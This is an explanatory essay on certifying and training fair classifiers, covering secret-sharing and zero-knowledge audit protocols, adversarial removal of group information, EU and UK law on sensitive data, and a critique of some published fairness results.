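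They also tried *projected gradients*, which remove from each update the part that would push the model further past the limit. This method satisfied the proxy only by shrinking the weights, which changes no decisions, so the classifier was as unequal as before. The logistic loss discourages such shrinking during training, but nothing discourages it at certification, when a modeler could scale down a finished model's weights until it passed. A regulator should therefore have the joint computation count actual acceptances too.

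### Speed and accuracy

Training on a laptop took between 1 minute for 512 German credit records and 111 minutes for 65,536 stop-and-frisk records, with Adult at 43 minutes. Certification took less than a second on every dataset. The training times cover ten passes through the data and exclude the preparation of multiplication triples. The accuracy experiments ran longer, for about 15,000 updates each, or almost 60 passes on Adult, which would take a little over four hours at the reported speed. That is still practical for a lender that retrains its model every few months.

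Accuracy stayed within 4% of the standard solver's across six datasets, at every level of constraint strictness tested. Kilbertus and colleagues measured this with separate, unencrypted code that simulates the fixed-point arithmetic, which made it easy to switch each approximation on and off.

COMPAS was the hardest case. Weller and his collaborators imposed the constraint on seven sensitive attributes at once, one of which had only ten positive cases in the training data. As they tightened the constraint, their model began giving nearly everyone the negative answer, sooner than the standard solver's model did. A model that gives everyone the negative answer has perfect impact parity, so it would be certified.

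### What the method takes on trust

If the modeler and the regulator collude, they can add 6 and 11 and read User 1's attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues assume they don't collude, and their security proof covers only parties that follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can from it. Assuming that the modeler follows the protocol is hard to reconcile with the verification task, which exists because a modeler might cheat. A lender willing to swap models might also be willing to enter false numbers into the joint computation.

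Users also have to report their attributes truthfully, because nobody can read the attributes to check them. A share looks equally random whatever value it hides, so unless the parties add a check, a user who shares a 5 instead of a 1 counts as five members of the group.

The method also protects privacy less than it first appears to. In fair training, the modeler sees every user's address, income and other features, and may be able to guess the encrypted attribute from them. Encrypting everything would only double the computation, but the modeler could then no longer explore its own data for errors, and the regulator could not check the data that users supply.

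If the certified model is swapped for another, the swap is discovered only if someone challenges a decision on which the two models disagree. Rejected applicants can't know whether the certified model would have accepted them, so the check depends on people complaining more or less at random.

The protocol also handles only linear models, but others soon extended certification to more kinds of model. Segal, Adi and colleagues (*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, 2020) developed a privacy-preserving test that works on any trained model, and Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (*PrivFair*, 2022) released a software library for auditing models by secure multi-party computation.

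### When nobody has supplied the attribute

Encryption helps only if users are willing to state their group. Weller and Carolyn Ashurst surveyed what can be done without such data in *Fairness Without Demographic Data* (2023). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) lists options for measurement, including inferring people's characteristics statistically, using signals that correlate with them, and linking the records to another dataset that contains them.

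Inferring sensitive attributes can distort the disparity an audit measures. If an auditor guesses race from addresses, black applicants who live in mostly white areas will often be misclassified. If the lender treats them better than other black applicants, the audit will misstate the gap between racial groups.

*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods by what is known about the sensitive attribute. If some records include the attribute, semi-supervised learning can also use the records that lack it. If the attribute exists but is private, methods can add privacy guarantees, as *Blind Justice* does. If it is missing altogether, a developer can still aim for similar accuracy across whatever groups the data contain, but can't confirm that this helped any particular group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) still describes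 the area as emerging.

### Proofs instead of joint computation

Much of the later cryptographic work uses zero-knowledge proofs. The company publishes a *commitment* to its model, which hides the model but, like the hash in *Blind Justice*, exposes any later change. It then proves to an auditor that the committed model has some property. A company that cheats in the computation will almost certainly fail to convince the auditor, who therefore no longer needs to assume that the company follows the protocol.

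*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), an early example of such certification with Weller as last author, lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree fairly. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their income exceeds $40,000. The training algorithm limits how much the answer to each question reveals about the sensitive attribute, and the proof shows that the company kept to the limit. In the paper's experiments, the limit made trees fairer. But small amounts of information can add up over many questions, so the proof doesn't establish the final gap between groups.

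Three later systems prove properties of the model's results: *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) and *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What the company proves | Reported cost | Source of the group data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | It trained its tree within the limit | Under 2 minutes | The company's training records |
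| OATH | The gap among real applicants is below a threshold | About 0.2 seconds per applicant, plus 83 minutes for an audit that checks 7,600 decisions | Applicants tell the company |
| FairZK | A bound on the gap, computed from the weights | 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights | Published or third-party statistics |
| AudiFair | The model passes a fairness test before deployment | 42 seconds to prove and 2 to check, for 100 small trees and 10,000 test records | Test data generated for the audit |

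Franzese and colleagues point out two ways to cheat a system that certifies only training. A company could train on data it has made up to look easy, or certify one model and use another. OATH guards against both by auditing real decisions. Each applicant sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the answer. The company later proves that the gap over all applications is small enough, and the auditor has it prove that a random sample of answers came from the certified model. If the company's cheating shifts the measured gap by $\varepsilon$ and the auditor samples $\nu$ decisions from each group, the company escapes detection with probability at most

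$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\nu = 3{,}800$, that is about five in a billion. The auditor can discover a swapped model without anyone complaining, and the model need not be linear. OATH still assumes that applicants are truthful and that nobody colludes. It also gives up the privacy that motivated *Blind Justice*, because the company sees every applicant's sensitive attribute. Worse, the company uses the attribute to set a separate score threshold for each group, which is disparate treatment.

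FairZK avoids individual records. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

$$\tfrac14\left|\langle w, \delta\rangle\right| + \tfrac12\langle |w|, \Delta\rangle,$$

where $w$ holds the model's weights, $\delta$ the differences between the groups' average features, and $\Delta$ the furthest that anyone's features lie from their group's average. A similar calculation, layer by layer, covers neural networks. This made it possible to certify far larger models. In *FairProof* (2024), which certifies how fairly a network treats each individual, a proof for a network with only 130 weights took around four minutes per decision, according to Franzese and colleagues.

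The bound can be too loose to be informative. With a single feature of weight 1, group averages 0.5 apart and people within 2 units of their group's average, the bound is 1.125, although no gap can exceed 1. Dividing the weight by ten lowers the bound to about 0.11, but a lender that accepts everyone whose predicted probability is above one half will make the same decisions. Because the bound limits the gap in average predicted probabilities, shrinking the weights can lower it without making decisions fairer, as with the proxy in *Blind Justice*. Zhang and colleagues report that the bound closely tracks measured fairness in their experiments, but those models had not been adjusted to pass an audit.

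AudiFair tests the model on data that neither side can manipulate, partly because the parties generate the randomness together by *coin tossing*. It is designed to work even if the company is dishonest, and it needs nothing from real applicants. The result therefore depends on how closely the test data resemble the people who later apply, and a certificate issued in advance can't show which model the company uses after deployment. Two of the same researchers worked on *ZKBoost* (2026), which lets a company prove that it correctly trained a popular kind of tree model on a committed dataset. Its fixed-point version is nearly as accurate as ordinary floating-point training, but the proof doesn't show whether the model is fair.

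### European law and actual use

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as race, religion and health, though not sex. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that a company can't justify using such data by its "legitimate interests" and will often need explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, process special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

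The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, puts this permission in a new Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the permission now also covers providers of other AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. A provider of a high-risk system must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict any reuse, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data after correcting the bias. In January, EU data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test, according to the National Law Review, and the negotiators reinstated it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same law delays the obligations on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so much of the duty to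 look for bias will apply well after the permission took effect.

Under Article 4a, a lender could cite secret sharing as one of its security measures. But if secret sharing lets the lender measure bias without reading anyone's race, a court might doubt that storing race in readable form was ever strictly necessary. The GDPR may also change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October the member states agreed their position on a separate data omnibus, which is not yet law.

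Organisations have used this kind of cryptography to measure disparities, but not yet to certify lenders. Boston employers have pooled encrypted payroll data to calculate pay gaps by sex and race without showing one another their figures. In 2022 Meta announced a plan to split Instagram users' survey answers about race among outside institutions, so that it could compare how its products treat different groups without holding the answers itself. xD's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, a US government demonstration rather than a working audit, shows how a model's owner could measure its performance by group using sensitive data the owner can't access.

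## Training a neural network to hide group membership, and checking the result

The linear models in *Blind Justice* score each applicant with a weighted sum of features, so training can directly limit how much the scores differ between groups. A neural network computes many such sums in layers and applies nonlinear functions between them, so it can also pick up combinations of features that reveal someone's race. Adel and colleagues add one layer to an existing network, which learns to keep information that helps predict the label and remove information that reveals the group.

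### One network with two classifiers

The added layer, $g$, sits just below the network's output and turns each person's features into a short list of numbers, $x' = g(x)$, known as a *representation*. Two classifiers read this list. The label classifier $f'$ predicts the label, and the adversary $\phi'$ predicts the sensitive attribute $z$. The objective is

$$\min_{g,\,f'} \; \max_{\phi'} \; \Big[ L\big(f'(g(x)),\, y\big) \;-\; \beta\, L\big(\phi'(g(x)),\, z\big) \Big],$$

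where $L$ is a classifier's average error and $\beta$ sets how much hiding the group matters relative to accuracy. (The published formula has the adversary maximising its own error. This must be a slip, because the text has it maximising its accuracy.)

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. For each weight, the program calculates a gradient, the rate at which the error rises as the weight increases, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Both classifiers adjust their own weights this way, so the adversary keeps getting better at predicting the group. But before the adversary's gradient reaches $g$, the program reverses its sign and multiplies it by $\beta$, so that $g$ changes in ways that make the adversary's task harder. Researchers had already used this *gradient reversal* to build models that work on data from two different sources.

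Suppose for one weight in $g$ the label classifier's gradient is 0.5 and the adversary's is 0.4. With $\beta = 0.8$, the net gradient is $0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.18$, so the program lowers the weight, which improves the label prediction but also helps the adversary a little. With $\beta = 2$, the net gradient is $-0.3$, so the program raises the weight, which makes the group harder for the adversary to predict but makes the label prediction somewhat less accurate.

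If $x'$ reveals nothing about the group, its values have the same distribution in both groups, so any rule that uses only $x'$ must accept the same share of each. This ensures impact parity for the label classifier and for any other classifier later built on the same representation. Like impact parity itself, hiding group membership reduces accuracy when the groups' true labels differ, because a representation that identified every creditworthy applicant would also contain information about their group.

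The trained network can make decisions without the sensitive attribute, which satisfies treatment parity. But the developer has to read the attribute during training, a requirement that *Blind Justice* avoids.

Adel and colleagues target disparate mistreatment by weighting the adversary's error on each person by the label classifier's error on that person. People whose labels the network predicts correctly hardly count, so $g$ has to hide group membership mainly among the people whose labels it gets wrong. Restricting this to people who share the same true label targets only false positives or only false negatives.

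This is another proxy constraint, and it is imperfect because the adversary has the least information when both groups have the same number of mistakes, rather than the same error rate. The COMPAS data contains 3,175 black defendants and 2,103 white defendants, so equal numbers of mistakes would make the error rate about 50% higher for white defendants.

### Separate networks and diverse batches

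Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, had already used adversarial training to remove a sensitive attribute from a hidden layer, mainly to study how the choice of data for the adversary affects fairness. Adel and colleagues contrast their design with methods that give the adversary a separate network, including one by David Madras and colleagues that trains up to four networks. They argue that using a single network avoids the instability that adversarial training is known for. Their design is easier to fit to an existing model, but $g$ and the adversary still have opposing objectives, and Adel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the usual problems remain.

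One of these is *mode collapse*. Networks learn from small batches of records, and if the batches cover only a few kinds of people, $g$ can hide those people's group from the adversary while still revealing everyone else's. The remedy is to make each batch as varied as possible. The program starts with a few random records and a pool of candidates. It uses a one-class support vector machine to learn the outline of the records chosen so far, adds the candidate that fits that outline worst, and repeats until the batch is full. These batches over-represent unusual people, so they no longer mirror the population whose acceptance rates the developer wants to equalise.

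### What the theorem bounds

Adel and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the distance between the two groups' data distributions, $P_0$ and $P_1$. The distance, $\text{disc}$, depends on a chosen class of classifiers. Each pair of classifiers in the class has a disagreement rate for each group, and the distance is the largest difference between the two groups' rates for any pair. If one classifier in a pair rejects everyone, the other disagrees with it about exactly the people it accepts, so their disagreement rate in each group is the second classifier's acceptance rate. The distance is therefore at least as large as the acceptance-rate gap of every classifier in the class, as long as the class includes the classifier that rejects everyone.

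With $n$ training records split equally between the groups, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\text{disc}(P_0, P_1) \;\le\; \text{disc}(\hat P_0, \hat P_1) + \tfrac12\,(R_0 + R_1) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat P_0$ and $\hat P_1$ are the training samples and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure. If the groups look alike in the training data, they also look alike in the population, up to the last two terms. For a training set the size of the one from COMPAS and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term alone is about 0.06.

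$R_0$ and $R_1$ are *Rademacher complexities*, which measure how rich the class is, meaning how closely its best classifier can match labels assigned by tossing a coin for each person in the sample. A class that can match any sequence of tosses can fit noise, so its fit to a sample is a poor guide to its fit to the population.

These complexity terms depend on the best match anywhere in the class. Training picks one member of the class and doesn't change the class itself, so Adel and colleagues can't be right to interpret training the label classifier as shrinking the terms. More data or a smaller class would shrink them. A $g$ that gave everyone nearly the same representation might also shrink them, but training the label classifier pushes $g$ away from this. The theorem therefore doesn't connect accuracy with fairness in the way the paper suggests.

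The theorem also concerns the original features, whose distribution training cannot change. Applying it to $x'$ would require accounting for every $g$ that training could have produced from the same data, which makes the complexity terms larger.

### Results, and some figures that don't fit

The sensitive attribute was race in the COMPAS experiments and sex in the Adult experiments. Adel and colleagues repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data, with 60% of the records for training, 20% for choosing $\beta$ and 20% for testing. They chose a $\beta$ of 0.3 for COMPAS and 0.8 for Adult.

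| | Accuracy | Acceptance-rate gap | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no fairness term | 89.3% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS, added layer | 88.4% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, diverse batches | 88.7% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adult, no fairness term | 90.1% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Adult, added layer | 88.6% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adult, diverse batches | 89.0% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

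Taken at face value, the results show that the network lost about one percentage point of accuracy and most of the disparity disappeared. Diverse batches improved accuracy slightly but left a larger acceptance gap on COMPAS. With diverse batches, a statistical test detected a difference between the two groups' representations less often. This favors diverse batches only weakly, because a test can miss a difference that exists.

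The COMPAS accuracy is hard to believe. In the same table, the unconstrained models from two earlier papers by Zafar and colleagues score 66.8% and 69.0%, the second with the advantage of a separate classifier for each race. Using a neural network doesn't explain the difference, since *FFB*, a large benchmark of fairness methods by Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), reports 67.1% for ordinary networks on a slightly larger version of the data. The 90.1% on Adult is also high, though less strikingly, compared with 85.4% in *FFB*.

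The starting gaps in acceptance rates are also larger than they should be. Acceptance rates can differ between groups because the classifier makes different errors on them or because their true labels differ, so the gap can't exceed the larger error-rate gap plus the difference in true-label rates. In Zafar and colleagues' count of the COMPAS data, reoffending rates differ by 0.13 between the groups, so the limit is $0.29 + 0.13 = 0.42$, but the table lists 0.60. For Adult, the limit is 0.56, but the table lists 0.71.

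The paper's printed formulas for error-rate gaps divide by the size of the whole group, which would loosen this limit, but the accuracy figure sets another. A model that is right about 89.3% of the 5,278 defendants makes about 565 mistakes. Even if all of these were white defendants wrongly cleared, the acceptance gap would be only 0.40. A similar calculation for Adult also gives about 0.40. The gap could be larger only if it were measured in average predicted probabilities, which the paper's formula allows, and those probabilities were oddly lopsided.

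So the starting gaps can't describe the ordinary yes-or-no decisions of models this accurate, and the fall from 0.60 to 0.08 isn't a reliable measure of the method's effect. Han and colleagues measured a more typical starting gap of 0.17 on COMPAS, and the error rates of Zafar and colleagues' model imply one of about 0.27. The final gap of 0.08 may still be right and the method may still work, but the paper gives too little detail to tell what caused the discrepancy.

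### What a stronger classifier can recover

A network can reduce its adversary to guessing without hiding the group. In the published design, the adversary is a single output layer, so it can only draw a straight boundary through the representation. Suppose $x'$ consists of two numbers. Half of group A gets $(1, 1)$ and half gets $(-1, -1)$, while half of group B gets $(1, -1)$ and half gets $(-1, 1)$. With the usual logistic loss, the adversary can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to A, as if $x'$ held no information. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for everyone in A and -1 for everyone in B. A label classifier that accepts people whose numbers add up to more than 1 would accept half of A and nobody in B.

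Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this kind of failure in practice. By the end of training, their adversaries did no better than chance, but new classifiers trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better, across several tasks and attributes. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem, although a stronger adversary usually reduced how much a later classifier could recover.

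If a lender uses only the network's own decisions, any information about group membership left in the representation matters less than the acceptance rates, which the lender can calculate directly. The leftover information matters much more if the lender gives the representation to another team and promises that any model built on it will be fair.

Weller worked on a later answer to the objection. *Scalable Infomin Learning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the adversary with a formula. For each batch of data, the program picks 200 new random directions through the representation, and each direction reduces a person's list of numbers to a single number. The program squashes that number into a fixed range and also takes its square and cube. A standard calculation then finds the combination of these values that correlates most strongly with the sensitive attribute, and the network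 changes to weaken that correlation. In the two-number example, the sum of the numbers is 2 or −2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, so squaring the sum reveals the group.

On the Adult dataset, Chen and colleagues measured the remaining dependence on race on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.94 with no fairness term, 0.17 and 0.36 with two adversarial methods, and 0.08 with their own method. They gave each method roughly the same computing time, so longer training might have helped the adversarial methods. In an image test with three possible shapes, a classifier correctly recovered the shape from the adversarial representations about 55% of the time and from the new method's representations 32% of the time, which is about chance.

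The measure of leftover dependence relies on trained neural networks, so a stronger network might find more than 0.08. The usefulness scores are also puzzling, because Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the representation and the income label. That would allow over 98% accuracy on a dataset where ordinary networks reach about 85%.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

The benchmark by Han and colleagues comes close to a replication. It covers 14 datasets and more than 45,000 runs. It lists Adel and colleagues' method under adversarial debiasing, which the researchers tested with gradient reversal. The results were scattered, and giving the adversary more weight did not reliably make the model fairer. The best method overall was a penalty based on HSIC, a measure of how strongly predictions depend on the sensitive attribute.

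But the adversary in that benchmark takes the network's predictions as input, while Adel and colleagues' adversary takes a hidden layer. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, describes the same prediction-based design in the AIF360 toolkit, so most developers will probably try that design.

Recent comparisons give that family of methods little advantage. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), adversarial debiasing on Adult reached 81.6% accuracy with an acceptance gap of 16.3 percentage points between the sexes. That is about the gap Han and colleagues found with no fairness method at all. A plain penalty on the gap reached 82.4% accuracy and a gap of 1.3 points. Adversarial debiasing did much better in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), where it brought the acceptance rates on COMPAS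 almost exactly level. Yet a simple correction applied to an existing model's output did so too, at nearly the same accuracy. (The uncorrected COMPAS model was right 66.3% of the time, again close to the usual figure.)

Both papers propose alternatives to adversarial debiasing, so their results may be biased against it. Still, a developer who only needs equal acceptance rates should probably try a direct penalty first, and use adversarial training only when the representation itself has to hide the group.

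### Checking decisions, and handling the doubtful ones

In 2020, Weller and coauthors showed in *You shouldn't trust me* that feature-importance explanations, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction, do not reliably reveal discrimination. They are therefore no substitute for counting a model's decisions by group.

A model can pass the count and still be much less sure about some people than others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis that Weller coauthored, ask what an institution should do with uncertain predictions when a human makes the final decision. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

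$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for one of the two answers. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when $p$ is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would treat any probability between about 32% and 68% as uncertain.

Under *selective abstention*, the system hides uncertain predictions and the human decides those cases alone. Under *selective friction*, the human sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Either policy can discriminate even though everyone faces the same uncertainty threshold. For example, a lender's records often contain less information, or less reliable information, about people from groups that lenders used to turn away. The model will then be uncertain about a larger share of these applicants, and abstention will send more of them to slower manual review, where the result depends on which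 loan officer they get.

Sargeant and colleagues consider this under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They doubt that either policy is direct discrimination, because entropy depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination is the likelier claim. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Abstention is hard to defend on that test because less harmful alternatives exist. A lender could correct the model's probabilities for the affected group, use friction, or set different thresholds for different groups. (The last option could itself invite a claim of direct discrimination, which the law does not generally let a lender justify.)

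Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction on legal grounds, because it puts everyone through the same process and keeps the prediction. But it may not lead to better decisions. In the worst case, the model leans towards granting a loan, but the loan officer sees the flag and refuses. If officers do this more often to one group, the warning harms the people it should protect. The paper cites evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already do well. It works through hypothetical cases and reports no experiment, so how often flags have this effect is unknown.

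British law also gives institutions mixed incentives. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a firm can avoid the safeguards for fully automated decisions by giving a human "meaningful" involvement, which still has no clear definition. A reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends might meet that standard, while one who overrides the model out of prejudice might expose the firm to a discrimination claim.

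Public bodies also have a duty to look for bias. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken the law by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, and no one had to prove that it was. Private lenders have no equivalent duty. For decisions with legal significance, Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's entropy, whether the system intervened, and whether and why the human agreed. With those records, an auditor could compare how often reviewers overrule the model for each group.
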